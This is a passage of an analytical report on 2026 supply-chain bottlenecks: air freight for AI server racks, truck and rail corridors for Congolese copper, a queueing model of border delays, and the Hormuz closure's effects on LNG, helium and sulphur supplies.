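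Airlines responded by moving aircraft to the Pacific. By late October, world capacity was about the same as a year earlier, but capacity from Asia to North America was 11% higher, according to DHL's *Air Freight Market Update* (2026). Demand between the two regions rose 13.5% that month, according to IATA figures in Cyprus Mail's *Air cargo grows more slowly as tariff pressure looms* (2026). The two figures come from different datasets, but they suggest that space was getting scarcer only slowly. Worldwide, Xeneta saw no extraordinary pressure on capacity in October, according to Blueconomy's *Natale si avvicina, il cargo aereo globale cresce* (2026), an Italian trade report. Rates still kept rising. Logistics Update Africa's *Air cargo tonnages from Africa rise 10% in October* gives an average spot rate of $3.67 from WorldACD, another data firm.

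| Period | Demand, on the year | Capacity, on the year | World spot rate per kg | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | +3.4% | +3.7% | $2.73 (November) | IATA; rate from Xeneta |
| February 2026 | +6% | +4% | $2.58 | Xeneta |
| March 2026 | −4.8% | −4.7% | – | IATA |
| June 2026 | +7% | +3% | $3.40 | Xeneta |
| September 2026 | +7.7% | +2.7% | – | IATA |
| October 2026 | +4.6% | +0.3% | $3.67 | IATA; rate from WorldACD |

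Estimates of how full the aircraft are differ even more than the rates do. For October, IATA reports 49.2% and Xeneta 63%. IATA counts only weight, while Xeneta also counts volume, and cargo often fills an aircraft's space before it reaches the weight limit. Both figures are averages that include half-empty return flights, so Dimerco's figure of 90% on the busiest routes could also be correct.

Air freight rates from Taiwan to the United States are much higher than the world average and have risen faster. They were $6.85 per kilogram in mid-2025, according to S&P Global (2025), and roughly $11 to $12 by October 2026, based on the Taiwanese press report cited earlier for the cost of flying a rack. The increase adds roughly $7,500 to $9,300 to that cost, or about 0.2% of the rack's price.

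New aircraft won't bring much relief soon. About a third of the world's freighters are at least 30 years old, and the Journal of Commerce cites a best-case projection in which new deliveries cover only 12% of the shortfall. IBTimes UK's *Air Cargo Demand Growth To Slow in 2027* (2026) reports that a supplier dispute had halted production of Boeing's 777 freighter for almost two months by late October, and that Xeneta doesn't expect the Airbus A350 freighter before the end of 2027. Xeneta still forecasts that rates will fall 5–10% in 2027 if the Gulf airlines' capacity returns, but it expects rates from Asia to North America to hold up better than most because of AI cargo.

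### Whether servers moved to ships

Some cargo moved from aircraft to ships in 2026. Matson runs fast container ships from China to Long Beach, California, and Cox said in May that higher fuel costs and reduced air capacity were driving the change. He also linked a rise in "E-goods" volume to demand for data-centre servers and racks. Matson (2026) later reported that its China service carried 16% more containers in the third quarter than a year before, and credited the service's speed and reliability while Asian ports were congested. In August the Journal of Commerce (2026) wrote that developers were sending server racks by container and flying only the smallest and most valuable items, such as semiconductors.

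Dimerco told STAT Times that GPUs, control systems and fully assembled racks go by air, while cabling and empty racks can go by sea. Korean Air's cargo revenue rose 46% in the second quarter, when fuel was already expensive, and the airline credited AI chips, server racks and other data-centre equipment. IATA found that freighters gained market share from passenger aircraft in July, possibly because of larger or specialist shipments, according to ATC Network's *Air Cargo Demand Grows 3.9% in July* (2026). Xeneta also notes that disruption at sea pushed some goods from ships to aircraft.

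Part of the disagreement probably comes from the word "rack", which can mean a filled rack or just the empty steel cabinet. The cabinet costs very little compared with the $4 million of equipment that goes inside, so nobody needs to fly it. The Journal of Commerce also reports that the sea cargo came mainly from China, while Taiwan dominates the direct air route for AI servers. Ships most likely took empty cabinets, cooling and power equipment, and perhaps some cheaper servers, while filled racks kept flying. This would also make economic sense, since flying a filled rack pays for itself in less than three days of earlier use. But IATA's 56% air share is for 2025, and only customs data for 2026, split by mode of transport, could show whether the war changed it.

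### Whether transport has delayed data centres

IATA, the airlines' trade association, says that air cargo helped keep logistical bottlenecks from holding back AI investment in 2025. Dimerco, a freight forwarder, warns that even a two-day delay is very costly. Both have a commercial interest in these claims, since airlines benefit from appearing to have coped and forwarders benefit when delays sound frightening. Neither document includes a count of racks that arrived late.

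Freight rates suggest, indirectly, that long waits for aircraft are not the norm. A missing rack costs its owner at least $8,300 a day, or about $4.60 per kilogram of crated weight. An owner facing a week's wait for space would gain by paying up to $32 per kilogram extra to avoid it, nearly three times the full October rate from Taiwan. If week-long waits were common, AI shippers would have bid rates far above $12. This evidence is imperfect because many shippers fly under long-term contracts and higher bids can't create more room in a crowded cargo terminal.

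Production takes far longer than air freight, since a chip spends months in fabrication and packaging. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Korean Air's cargo head, Jaedong Eum, said that orders for high-bandwidth memory and processors already stretched two to three years ahead. AI companies can outbid e-commerce sellers for aircraft space, but there are few other buyers left for them to outbid for memory.

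Most construction companies also have no spare capacity until 2028 or 2029, an industry source told S&P Global (2026). This is only one person's estimate, but it suggests a wait of years, compared with days for transport delays. For some sites the grid connection takes longest, because a utility may need years to build the lines and substations for a large new customer.

At least 64 US data-centre projects, with about 29 gigawatts of potential demand, had been cancelled by August, according to S&P Global Energy figures in the Journal of Commerce. The journal links the cancellations to growing local opposition but doesn't break them down by cause. Twenty-nine gigawatts would run about 200,000 racks at 140 kilowatts each. The 46 freighters a day that now carry high-tech goods across the Pacific could deliver that many in about ten weeks if they carried only racks.

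Transport is more likely to delay the heavy equipment around the racks. Transformers and large chillers are too big for ordinary containers and need open-deck trucks for the last part of the trip. Data-centre suppliers compete for those trucks with construction, energy and manufacturing companies, according to a trucking executive quoted by S&P Global, and about 70% of the sites are now in rural areas. The executive sells trucking and gave no figures for late deliveries. Even so, one late transformer can leave hundreds of delivered racks idle.

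Air transport may be keeping up partly because the memory shortage limits how many racks are built. If memory makers catch up in 2028, rack output could grow faster than the freighter fleet. AI companies would then have to take more space from other shippers. Much of it could come from e-commerce, which made up more than half of trans-Pacific air shipments in 2024.

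## Land corridors and ports for minerals

The copper and cobalt mines around Kolwezi, in the south of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, are about 1,700 km by rail from the nearest seaport. Trucks carry most of their output through Zambia, on roads that Zambia's copper mines also use. Congo exports 2.5 to 3 million tonnes of copper a year, according to Africtelegraph's *La RDC expédie son premier cuivre aux États-Unis*. At 30 tonnes to a truck, copper alone would fill 230 to 270 trucks a day. Most of the copper crosses into Zambia at one town, Kasumbalesa, according to TRT World's *DR Congo, Zambia begin talks after border closure*.

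### From the mine to the border

A typical load is 30 tonnes of copper cathode, the flat sheets of refined metal that many Congolese plants make on site. Other trucks carry cobalt hydroxide, concentrate or partly refined copper. The driver covers roughly 400 km to Kasumbalesa, where Congolese customs officers check the export papers and Zambian officers open a transit file. Zambia charges no import duty on cargo that only passes through, but it requires a bond, a financial guarantee that the cargo will leave the country.

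Trucks queue for an average of 72 hours at Kasumbalesa, and the line often stretches 40 km in peak weeks for copper concentrate, according to *Zambia Signs Trade Facilitation Agreement With Democratic Republic of Congo* (Mulenga, 2026). Mulenga doesn't say who measured the 72 hours, but the figure is consistent with a freight operator's account in *Copper volumes prompt route diversification* (Venter and Richardson, 2026) that drivers in the region frequently spend several days in border queues. In June 2026, Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo agreed to use the same documents and to try out a single clearance window at Kasumbalesa.

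Drivers have few ways around the town. Mulenga's report gives the same average wait for Mokambo, another crossing nearby. A route through Kambimba, which is much closer to Kolwezi, would lead to the Namibian port of Walvis Bay, but it is still under development. The railway to Angola avoids Zambia.

### Four routes to the sea

| Port | Distance from Kolwezi | Borders | Days from mine to port | Main causes of delay |
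|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durban, South Africa | about 3,000 km by road | 3 | 25–35 | Queues at three borders, hijacking, arrests of drivers |
| Dar es Salaam, Tanzania | about 2,400 km by road | 2 | at least 9 | Kasumbalesa queue, fast growth in port traffic |
| Beira, Mozambique | about 1,900 km by road | 3 | at least 8 | Queues at three borders |
| Lobito, Angola | 1,739 km by rail | 1 | 7–8 | Floods, derailments, old track in Congo |

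The road distances are approximate. The times for Dar es Salaam and Beira are minimums, which assume 400 km of driving a day and three days at Kasumbalesa. The same calculation gives about 11 days for Durban, but trucks from Kamoa-Kakula, a large copper mine near Kolwezi, took 25 days on average, according to Project Blue's *Ivanhoe Mines makes first shipment on the Lobito Atlantic Rail Corridor*. The actual times for Dar es Salaam and Beira are therefore probably well above the minimums too.

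In Freight News' *Plan for shifting logistics routes*, Duncan Bonnett, a consultant at Africa House, puts the truck journey to Durban at 30 to 35 days, of which only seven or eight are spent driving. In the other direction, cargo took more than 15 days on average to get from Durban to Kasumbalesa, with bottlenecks at the Beitbridge and Chirundu borders, according to a study of the corridor cited in Logupdate Africa's *From Durban to Kasumbalesa*.

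Crime and policing add to the delays on the Durban route. Mike Fitzmaurice, who speaks for the region's road hauliers, said in Freight News' *Dar es Salaam bags lion's share Copperbelt bulk freight* that hijackers were taking loads every month. Insurers charge extra for valuable cargo that crosses South Africa. TimesLIVE's *Immigration crackdown on drivers puts lucrative cross-border trade at risk* (2026) reported Fitzmaurice's complaint in July 2026 that South African police were arresting foreign drivers and detaining their trucks and cargo. Hauliers depend on foreign drivers because many South Africans refuse to drive to Congo.

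Copper has moved to other ports as a result. Fitzmaurice estimated in 2025 that 70% of the region's copper left through Dar es Salaam, with Durban, Beira and Walvis Bay sharing the rest. Bonnett describes a more even spread in 2026. Dar es Salaam is still growing, and handled 14.61 million tonnes of cargo for neighbouring countries in the year to June 2026, 17% more than the year before (Kalunga, 2026, *Zambia among key drivers as Dar es Salaam port transit cargo rises*).

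### What a tonne costs to move

Few mines publish their freight costs by route. Kamoa-Kakula spent an average of $0.29 per pound of copper on logistics across all its routes in the third quarter of 2026, according to its part-owner, Ivanhoe Mines (2026). That is about $640 a tonne, or about 5% of the copper price at the end of November.

Kamoa-Kakula paid more than twice as much for transport before it opened its own smelter. The concentrate it used to export was only 35–40% copper, and most of the rest was waste rock and sulphur. It now exports anodes, which are slabs of 99.7% copper. The mine expects to produce 300,000 to 350,000 tonnes of copper in 2027, which would weigh 750,000 to 1 million tonnes as concentrate. At that output, the smelter removes at least 450,000 tonnes a year from the roads and railways, more than the Lobito railway is expected to carry in 2026.

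Trucking rates depend on fuel prices and demand for trucks. Diesel reached $3.10 a litre in the mining towns in April 2026, adding about $20 a tonne to southbound freight rates, according to SMM's *Soaring Diesel Prices in DRC Mining Hubs* (2026). Rates fell by $50 to $70 a tonne in July 2025, after Congo stopped exporting cobalt and Kamoa-Kakula cut its output, according to SMM's *DRC's cobalt ban leads to lower freight rates and delayed ocean shipping* (2025).

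Cutting the trip from 25 days to 8 saves only about $45 in interest per tonne of copper, at 8% a year. The larger gain is that each truck makes more trips. Venter and Richardson report that a truck needs 35 to 40 days or more for a round trip between Kolwezi and Durban, but only 14 to 16 days for one to Lobito. The same truck can therefore move about two and a half times as much copper a year on the Lobito route. Long queues tie up trucks that would otherwise be collecting the next load, which raises freight rates.

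### What the Lobito railway carries

The Lobito line runs 1,289 km from the Angolan coast to the Congolese border and another 450 km on Congo's state railway to Kolwezi. Lobito Atlantic Railway, a consortium led by European companies, holds a 30-year concession for the Angolan part. The line's backers, including the American and European governments, present it as a western alternative to the crowded roads.

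Engineering News' *Lobito Atlantic Railway project, Angola* (2026) says the project should raise capacity tenfold, to about 4.6 million tonnes a year, and cut the cost of transporting minerals by 30%. According to NTU (2024), two trains a week were running from Congo in 2024, and the plan was for six international trains a day and a million tonnes of exports a year by the end of the decade.

The Lobito corridor carried about 96,000 tonnes of international cargo in 2024. Blueconomy's *Lobito, il corridoio che porterà rame e cobalto all'Atlantico* gives an estimate of 265,000 tonnes for 2025, while the railway's managing director gave an estimate of about 200,000 in inSüdthüringen's *Unabhängigkeit von China*. For 2026, the company set a target of about 400,000 tonnes, half of it Congolese copper and cobalt, according to allAfrica's *Angola* (2026). Much of the rest travels inland, including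 sulphur for the mines. *Corridor de Lobito, l'exploitant vise 375 000 tonnes en 2026* puts the target at 375,000 tonnes.

Even the lower target looks ambitious. Floods closed the section between Lobito and Huambo for about two months, and the first Congolese copper arrived after the repairs in June, according to Bloomberg's *Lobito railway receives first Congo shipment after flood repairs* (2026). To reach 375,000 tonnes in the other ten months, the railway would have to average 37,500 a month. It carried 27,000 in July, which the company described as a first. The total may include domestic freight, or cargo that trucks carried around the flooded section.

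If the railway carries 200,000 tonnes of copper and cobalt this year, that will equal 7–8% of Congo's copper exports. Dar es Salaam's transit traffic grew by about 2.1 million tonnes in one year, five times the railway's total target.

The rail trip from Kolwezi takes seven or eight days, which is already faster than any truck, although Argus' *Viewpoint* once suggested that it could take three. Carrying more cargo will require better track in Congo, where the Portuguese builder Mota-Engil was about to sign a 30-year concession in August, according to Bloomberg's *Mota-Engil said to win deal for US-backed Congo copper railway* (2026). A separate 830 km line would connect Zambia's mines, but construction hasn't started. The port would also need to expand, since it handled 1.85 million tonnes of all cargo in 2025, well under half of what the railway is supposed to carry eventually.

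When Zambia's roads flood, drivers look for another road, but the railway has no alternative route, so a broken bridge in Angola stops every train to the coast. The *May 2026 Lobito Corridor Intelligence Brief* (2026), an online digest, reports that a train carrying copper derailed near the Angolan border in March, killing at least three people.

### Why queues grow suddenly

Traffic can grow for years at a border post without causing much delay, and then a small further increase produces queues of several days. The simplest queueing model explains why. It has one lane, trucks that arrive at random, and clearance times that vary at random around an average. The mean wait is:

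wait = s × u / (1 − u)

Here s is the average time to clear one truck, and u is the share of the post's capacity in use. In this model, an arriving driver finds n trucks at the post with probability (1 − u) × uⁿ, so the average number of trucks ahead is u / (1 − u). Each takes an average of s to clear, which gives the formula.

Suppose an officer needs five minutes to clear each truck. At 80% of capacity, the mean wait is four clearance times, or 20 minutes. At 95% it is 19 clearance times, or 95 minutes, and at 99% it is more than eight hours. Traffic rises only 19% between 80% and 95% of capacity, but the wait becomes almost five times as long. The officer can't use idle time in a quiet hour to clear trucks that arrive later, and a post near capacity has little idle time to clear a backlog.

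The same fraction, u, determines how long a border post takes to recover from a closure. If the border shuts for D days, D × u days of full-capacity work pile up, and officers have only 1 − u of their capacity to spare for clearing it. The backlog therefore lasts D × u / (1 − u) days after reopening. A two-day closure takes 8 days to clear at a post that normally runs at 80% of capacity, and 38 days at one that runs at 95%.

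Real border posts differ from the model. Most have more than one lane, which shortens the wait because one slow truck doesn't block all the others. But trucks arrive in convoys, and one missing document can hold a driver for days. If arrivals and clearance times are both twice as irregular as the model assumes, the wait is roughly four times as long. Offices also close at night, and drivers switch to other crossings when they hear of a queue.

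The formula fails when trucks arrive faster than officers can clear them, because the queue keeps growing. This happened at Groblersbrug, a small post between South Africa and Botswana, after hauliers began using it to avoid new fees on the Zimbabwean side of Beitbridge, according to Briefly's *SA and Botswana Consider Moving Groblersbrug Border as Freight Congestion Worsens*. A post that clears 500 trucks a day but receives 525 will have 750 waiting after a month, and the last truck in line will take a day and a half to get through.

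### Testing the model against real delays

At 25 metres per truck, the 40 km queue at Kasumbalesa holds about 1,600 trucks. If each waits 72 hours, about 530 cross each day. That rate is plausible next to the 230 to 270 copper trucks, though the estimate combines a peak queue with an average wait.

The one-lane formula gives a 72-hour wait at that speed only if the post runs at 99.94% of capacity. A 1% fall in traffic would then cut the wait to about four hours. No border could stay that close to its limit for months, so random arrivals can't be the main cause of a 72-hour average. The more likely causes are incomplete papers, closed offices, and weeks in which more trucks arrive than the post can clear. Better paperwork could therefore shorten the queue a good deal without new lanes.

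Delays at other borders fit the model better. In May 2026 trucks took about 10.4 hours to cross South Africa's borders, up 13% from a week earlier, and about 5.9 hours to cross other borders in southern Africa, down 16%, according to the *Cargo Movement Update* (2026). At 90% of capacity, about 1.2% more traffic would lengthen a wait by 13%. The model therefore predicts weekly swings of this size at busy posts, but confirming this would require truck counts for each post.

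Port traffic is more erratic than truck traffic because ships arrive with thousands of containers at once. South Africa's ports handled 61,829 standard containers in that week of May, up from 42,364 the week before. Cargo that reaches the coast quickly may also just wait longer at the port. When trucking rates fell in July 2025, SMM reported unpredictable delays of 7 to 10 days in shipments from the ports.

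The closest thing to an experiment came in August 2024, when Zambia shut the border after Congolese transporters protested over their country's ban on imported beer and soft drinks. The two governments settled the dispute in two days. The model predicts a backlog of one to five weeks from such a closure, but Fastmarkets' *Logistics challenges in Africa continue despite Zambia-DRC border resolution* cites a copper trader who said it had no further impact. Perhaps the border post had more spare capacity than its queues suggest, or a two-day closure was hard to notice among the usual delays.

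The same trader blamed those usual delays for most of the rise in the Shanghai premium, the amount that buyers there pay above the exchange price for copper. The premium rose from $10–25 a tonne to $20–30 in a week, still a fraction of 1% of the copper price.

### Metals that hardly need a port

None of this applies to refined gallium. China produces about 900,000 kg a year, which would fill only thirty trucks, about as many as leave Congo with copper every three hours. Buyers can also ship the metal cheaply by air when a port is congested. New roads and cranes would therefore do almost nothing for the supply of refined gallium or germanium.

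Germanium is harder to move before refining. Ivanhoe's Kipushi mine in Congo has germanium in its ore but mainly produces zinc, of which it sold 69,384 tonnes in the third quarter of 2026. The zinc alone would fill more than 2,300 trucks, and the concentrate that contains it weighs more. Any germanium that leaves in the concentrate has to wait at the border with the other cargo. If a plant near the mine recovered the germanium, a few aircraft could carry a year's output.

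### Who refines the ore

A new railway gives a mine access to another port, but where the metal goes depends on the mine's owners and sales contracts. Most Congolese concentrate goes to Chinese smelters, according to Africtelegraph. It puts China's share of cobalt refining at more than 80%, slightly above the IEA's figure. Chinese companies also own some of the largest mines, and one of these companies, CMOC, became the world's biggest cobalt producer in 2023.

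The Lobito railway also serves Chinese miners, which account for this year's growth in its traffic, according to *Corridor de Lobito*. The shipping line Hapag-Lloyd has carried copper from Lobito to both Asia and Europe. Minerals shipped from Africa's Atlantic coast can still reach Chinese refineries, though the voyage is longer.

Some metal has gone to new buyers. In February 2026 Kamoa-Kakula made its first sale of anodes by this route, to the German copper refiner Aurubis, according to Engineering News' *Lobito Corridor railway project, Democratic Republic of Congo* (2026). Congo also sent a first cargo of copper to the United States under the two countries' minerals agreement, but Africtelegraph calls the cargo modest compared with Congo's usual exports. Even if all 200,000 tonnes of copper and cobalt carried by the railway went to Europe and America, more than 90% of Congo's copper would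 still leave by other routes, mostly for Asia.

Refining matters more for cobalt than for copper. Copper cathode is already refined, so a cable maker in any country can use it. Cobalt hydroxide must be refined first, and few refineries outside China could take it in large amounts. Export quotas, rather than a shortage of trucks, now limit how much cobalt leaves Congo.

Congo's government wants more refining done at home and has restricted exports of raw ore. Africanews' *DRC* (2026) identifies electricity as the main obstacle, because the country already has far less power than it needs. Kamoa-Kakula has made some progress with its smelter, but the anodes still need final refining abroad.

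## Closed straits and the 2026 Hormuz disruption

The harm from a closed strait depends mostly on whether ships can go around it. When they can, as with the Red Sea, buyers wait longer for one delivery and pay more for freight. When the goods are made behind the strait, as is mostly the case with the Strait of Hormuz, they may have no way out, and deliveries then stop until the strait reopens.

### The detour around Africa

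In late 2023 Houthi forces in Yemen began attacking merchant ships in the southern Red Sea, and most container lines stopped using the route. A ship from Shanghai to Rotterdam sails about 10,500 nautical miles through the Red Sea and the Suez Canal, or about 14,000 around southern Africa. At 14 knots, the detour adds roughly ten days.

The first ship to take the longer route arrives ten days late, but the ships behind it follow at the usual intervals. A European factory with ten days of extra stock could therefore keep running however long the attacks lasted. The extra time at sea costs about $670 in interest on a container of copper.

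The detour also ties up ships. A weekly service needs one ship for every week of the round trip, so adding 20 days at sea requires about three more ships. When shipping lines move vessels to cover the gap, freight rates rise on other routes too. Filled AI racks mostly avoided the disruption because they travel by air, and copper shipped from East Africa to China doesn't pass through the Red Sea.

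The Strait of Hormuz is the only exit from the Persian Gulf by sea. Pipelines allow some oil to bypass it, including one that crosses Saudi Arabia to Yanbu on the Red Sea. The shortest sea route from Yanbu to Asia passes Yemen.

Liquefied natural gas (LNG) and sulphur have no such pipelines. Helium can leave Qatar by truck in insulated containers, but Qatar recovers it from natural gas while preparing the gas for export. If the gas tankers can't sail, the gas plants stop and there is no new helium to put on the trucks.

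### Hormuz from February to December

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within hours, Iran's Revolutionary Guards were warning ships by radio not to enter the Strait of Hormuz. They then attacked merchant ships and laid mines. Insurers withdrew cover in early March, which kept away many owners who might have risked the trip.

A ceasefire in April did not reopen the strait, and the US Navy began to blockade Iran's ports. In May the Navy started escorting merchant ships. The US and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June that allowed safe passage for 60 days, but it lasted only three weeks. Iran struck several ships in early July, and the American blockade resumed on 14 July. On 10 November Iran said the strait would stay shut until the United States met its conditions.

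Estimates of current traffic through the strait differ widely. IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Status Today* reports about seven crossings a day in the week to 5 December, against 85 before the war. That count covers only ships that broadcast their position, and many escorted ships switch off their transponders to avoid attack. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) reports US naval figures of 128 assisted crossings in four days of late November, or 32 a day. The article's figure for normal traffic is also higher, at 138 a day in 2025, because it counts more kinds of vessel.

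Two other figures support the higher estimate. The US military's total of escorted ships passed 3,000 by 25 October and 4,000 by 4 December, or about 25 a day. UKMTO, a British agency that monitors shipping security, put traffic at 65% below the pre-war level, according to IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Latest* (2026). Actual traffic is therefore probably between a quarter and a third of normal, several times what the public trackers show.

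Gulf oil exports have fallen less than ship counts suggest. Tan (2026), in *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*, found only a dozen visible commodity vessels over a September weekend, while producers kept exporting oil on tankers with their transponders off. The tracking firm Vortexa estimated that Gulf oil flows, excluding Iran's, were at 81% of the pre-war level that month (Strategic Energy Map, *Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Pipelines, escorts and shuttle tankers that transfer their cargo outside the strait helped sustain these flows.

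Shipping less valuable cargoes is harder to justify when the risks are this high. A US official said in November that insurance for a single transit had reached $64 million. The official was probably describing a large oil tanker, and a bulk carrier would cost much less to insure. But a standard 45,000-tonne cargo of sulphur was worth only about $45 million at September prices, so even a fraction of the $64 million premium would add greatly to its cost.

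### Damage at Ras Laffan

Iranian missiles hit Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, in March. They damaged two LNG trains (production lines that cool gas into a liquid) and Pearl, a plant that turns gas into liquid fuels. Reopening the strait would not repair this damage. However, equipment that still works would normally produce most of the output Ras Laffan has lost.

The two damaged trains account for 17% of Qatar's LNG capacity, according to Arab News' *Qatar to begin LNG production from North Field East expansion*. Energy minister Saad Al-Kaabi said on 5 December that they would restart in mid to late 2029. Cabral (2026), in *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*, reports that Pearl should be running within weeks.

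QatarEnergy, the state company that runs the complex, has declared force majeure, a contract term that excuses a seller from deliveries it can't make. The declaration for the two damaged trains lasts until they are repaired. The company extends its other declarations from time to time, depending on conditions in the strait.

The June truce roughly tested how much Qatari LNG the closure itself was holding back. Zawya's *QatarEnergy ready to restart LNG output, reach current capacity in one month* cites a source who said the undamaged trains could be back at full output in a month. Business Standard's *Qatar brings more LNG tankers through Strait of Hormuz as exports rise* gives two months after a safe reopening for most production to return. Before the truce collapsed, Qatar loaded just over 300,000 tonnes of LNG in the week to 19 June, about a fifth of its normal rate.

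Nobody has published how badly the missiles damaged the helium equipment. If helium output follows LNG output, damage to the LNG trains removed about 5% of world supply and the strait's closure removed another 25%. On these figures, most of Qatar's helium could return within a couple of months of the strait reopening, although CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports that full repairs would take at least three years.

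Qatar also expects to start the first of four new LNG trains in the first half of 2027. Each is designed to produce about 8 million tonnes a year, so two would more than replace the 13 million tonnes lost to the damage. Other new trains will be delayed because custom-made equipment for them can't get through the strait, according to Qatar Day's *Qatar's First North Field East LNG Train to Begin Production in 2027* (2026).

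### Whether the helium shortage cut chip output

The president of Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, told CBS News (*Helium in short supply as Iran war continues*) that 40–50% of the machines in its factory use helium and that without it "everything gets shut down". A physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) said a substitute such as neon could cost 10,000 times as much.

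Qatar produced about 30% of the world's helium before the war, and Taiwan depended on Qatari supplies more than any other large buyer. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, found that Qatar supplied nearly 88% of the rare gases, including helium, that Taiwan's chipmakers imported in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

Chipmakers' suppliers must have mattered more than their helium stocks in getting them through nine months of closure. Helium travels as a liquid at −269°C, and a container keeps it liquid for about 45 days before it starts to boil away, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*, a Vietnamese press report. Helium kept as a gas leaks only 0.1–1% a month, but it takes up far more room. The memory maker SK Hynix said early in the crisis that it had enough inventory and several suppliers.

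American helium filled much of the gap. US exports have risen 70% since the war began, CBS News reports, and suppliers have been drawing on helium stored in salt caverns in the United States and Germany. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that by July the United States was the largest source of helium and other noble gases for all three.

But that probably didn't replace all the lost supply. Roughly assuming that US exports made up a fifth of world supply before the war, a 70% rise would cover 14 of the 30 percentage points lost. Some buyers had to use less, as spot prices tripled and suppliers rationed their customers. A University of Chicago laboratory was offered half of what it had used the year before and had to decide which instruments to give up.

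Chipmakers were better able to pay for helium because it is a small part of what a chip costs to make. They use about a fifth of the world's supply. If they had kept all of their share and nobody had replaced any of Qatar's helium, other users would have had to cut back by 37.5%. So laboratories could face a severe shortage while chip factories ran normally.

The available evidence suggests that they did. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace in November that she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant. One of Polar's three suppliers has rationed it, but the company still plans to double its capacity.

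Trade data provide a further check, but with a delay. AI chips shipped before about late June came from wafers fabricated before the war, so strong spring exports are little evidence of whether the war reduced production. A serious loss of wafers in March or April would have shown up in the data from the summer onwards, but air cargo demand from Asia to North America was still growing strongly in October. That demand includes all cargo, and chip output might have grown even faster with more helium. Even so, a large fall in AI chip output looks very unlikely, especially since memory was already the tighter limit.

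In *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US*, Yu (2026) was still warning in July of a threat to chipmaking. Part of that threat has moved to the United States. Wang (2026) notes in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that Asian chipmakers again depend heavily on one country. Most American helium comes from a single plant in Wyoming. An accident there would be worse now than before the war, and the US government sold its federal helium reserve in 2024.

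Equipment to capture and clean used helium exists, but chipmakers publish little about how much they recover, so it is unclear how much helium factories have saved by recycling.

### From sulphur to nickel and copper

Oil refineries and gas plants remove sulphur from their products because environmental rules require it. Other companies burn the sulphur to make sulphuric acid for mines and refiners, and each tonne of sulphur yields about three tonnes of acid. East Asia Forum (2026) attributes the severity of the shortage to the closed strait, this dependence on a by-product, and the export limits that followed.

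The Gulf produces about 20 million tonnes of sulphur a year, a quarter of the world total. S&P Global's *Sulfur markets* puts the Middle East's share of exports at 47%. *Manufactured Criticalities* (Laing and Roychoudhury, 2026) multiplies the Gulf's output by three to get a possible shortfall of 60 million tonnes of sulphuric acid, about as much as all metal processing uses. This is an upper limit, since some Gulf sulphur is used in the region and some is still exported.

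High sulphur prices can't bring much new supply because nobody refines more oil to sell the sulphur. Sulphur cost around $500 a tonne just before the war, already more than three times its early-2024 price. In mid-September it cost about $1,005 a tonne delivered to Indonesia, according to SMM's *Downstream Maintains Cautious Purchasing, Intermediate Product Payables in the Doldrums This Week*.

#### Indonesian nickel

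Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel and bought about 75% of its sulphur from the Middle East. The sulphur goes to high-pressure acid leaching (HPAL) plants, which dissolve low-grade ore in hot acid under pressure. These plants account for at most 30% of the country's nickel, according to Interfax's *Индонезия резко снизила минимальные цены на никелевую руду*. Most of the rest comes from furnaces that don't need the acid.

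On 6 March CNA reported that HPAL plants held one to two months of sulphur on average. An analyst at the consultancy Project Blue expected them to start cutting production in April if they found no other supply. In May, Benchmark Mineral Intelligence said shortages had forced some refiners to produce less, according to the Canadian Mining Journal.

The plants found some other supply. SMM's *Indonesia's Sulphur and Sulphuric Acid Import and Export Data for August* (2026) shows that Indonesia imported 275,300 tonnes of sulphur that month, 62% less than in July. July's imports were unusually large, at about 726,000 tonnes, and the average for the two months was well above the August 2025 figure. Much of July's cargo probably left the Gulf during the truce.

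Canada was the largest supplier in August, with 76,100 tonnes. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates together still supplied 43%. Hormuz was therefore not completely closed to sulphur, unless all of their sulphur had already been in ports or warehouses outside the strait.

By autumn the main problem was cost. HPAL uses more than ten tonnes of sulphur for each tonne of nickel, so at $990 a tonne, the sulphur cost almost $10,000 per tonne of nickel. Nickel sold for about $15,800 a tonne. Plants also earn money from cobalt and use heat from their acid units, but little was left for ore, wages and debt. SMM's *Downstream Demand Shows No Improvement as Nickel Intermediate Prices Diverge* reported in late September that some producers had resumed output after restocking, while others were still cutting output because of high costs.

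The cuts had little effect on buyers because the world already had too much nickel. SMM described the supply of HPAL plants' main product as ample, and its price was weak. The analysis firm Euler expects Indonesia's nickel supply to fall in 2026 for the first time in years, but not by enough to cause a world shortage, according to Fakti.bg's *For the first time in years*.

Some of the lost nickel was due to drought rather than the war. Mining Weekly's *Indonesia nickel hub to cut production on El Niño-driven drought* (2026) reports that a large industrial park on Sulawesi told smelters to cut output in September because it was short of cooling water. Those smelters use furnaces, so attributing every Indonesian cut to the Hormuz disruption would overstate its effect.

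#### Congolese and Chilean copper

Almost 45% of the Democratic Republic of Congo's copper depends on acid leaching, according to IEA figures in *Acid test*. CNA reported that the country imported 1.3 to 1.4 million tonnes of sulphur in 2025, mostly from the Middle East. It also quoted a logistics source in Zambia saying that southern Africa's 900,000 tonnes of stock would last only a few weeks.

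That warning doesn't fit its own numbers very well. The stock equals about eight months of Congo's imports. Even if the region's other countries together used as much sulphur as Congo, the stock would last about four months. Perhaps much of it already belonged to particular mines, which would leave the others exposed. The IEA later reported that some producers were down to 30–60 days of sulphur or acid.

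Some mines can get acid from copper smelters, which produce it as a by-product. Laing and Roychoudhury estimate that the Kamoa-Kakula smelter in Congo could supply 600,000 to 700,000 tonnes a year, about a third of the country's demand. Their demand figure of 2 million tonnes looks low, because Congo's sulphur imports alone would make about 4 million tonnes of acid. The smelter's share may be closer to a seventh.

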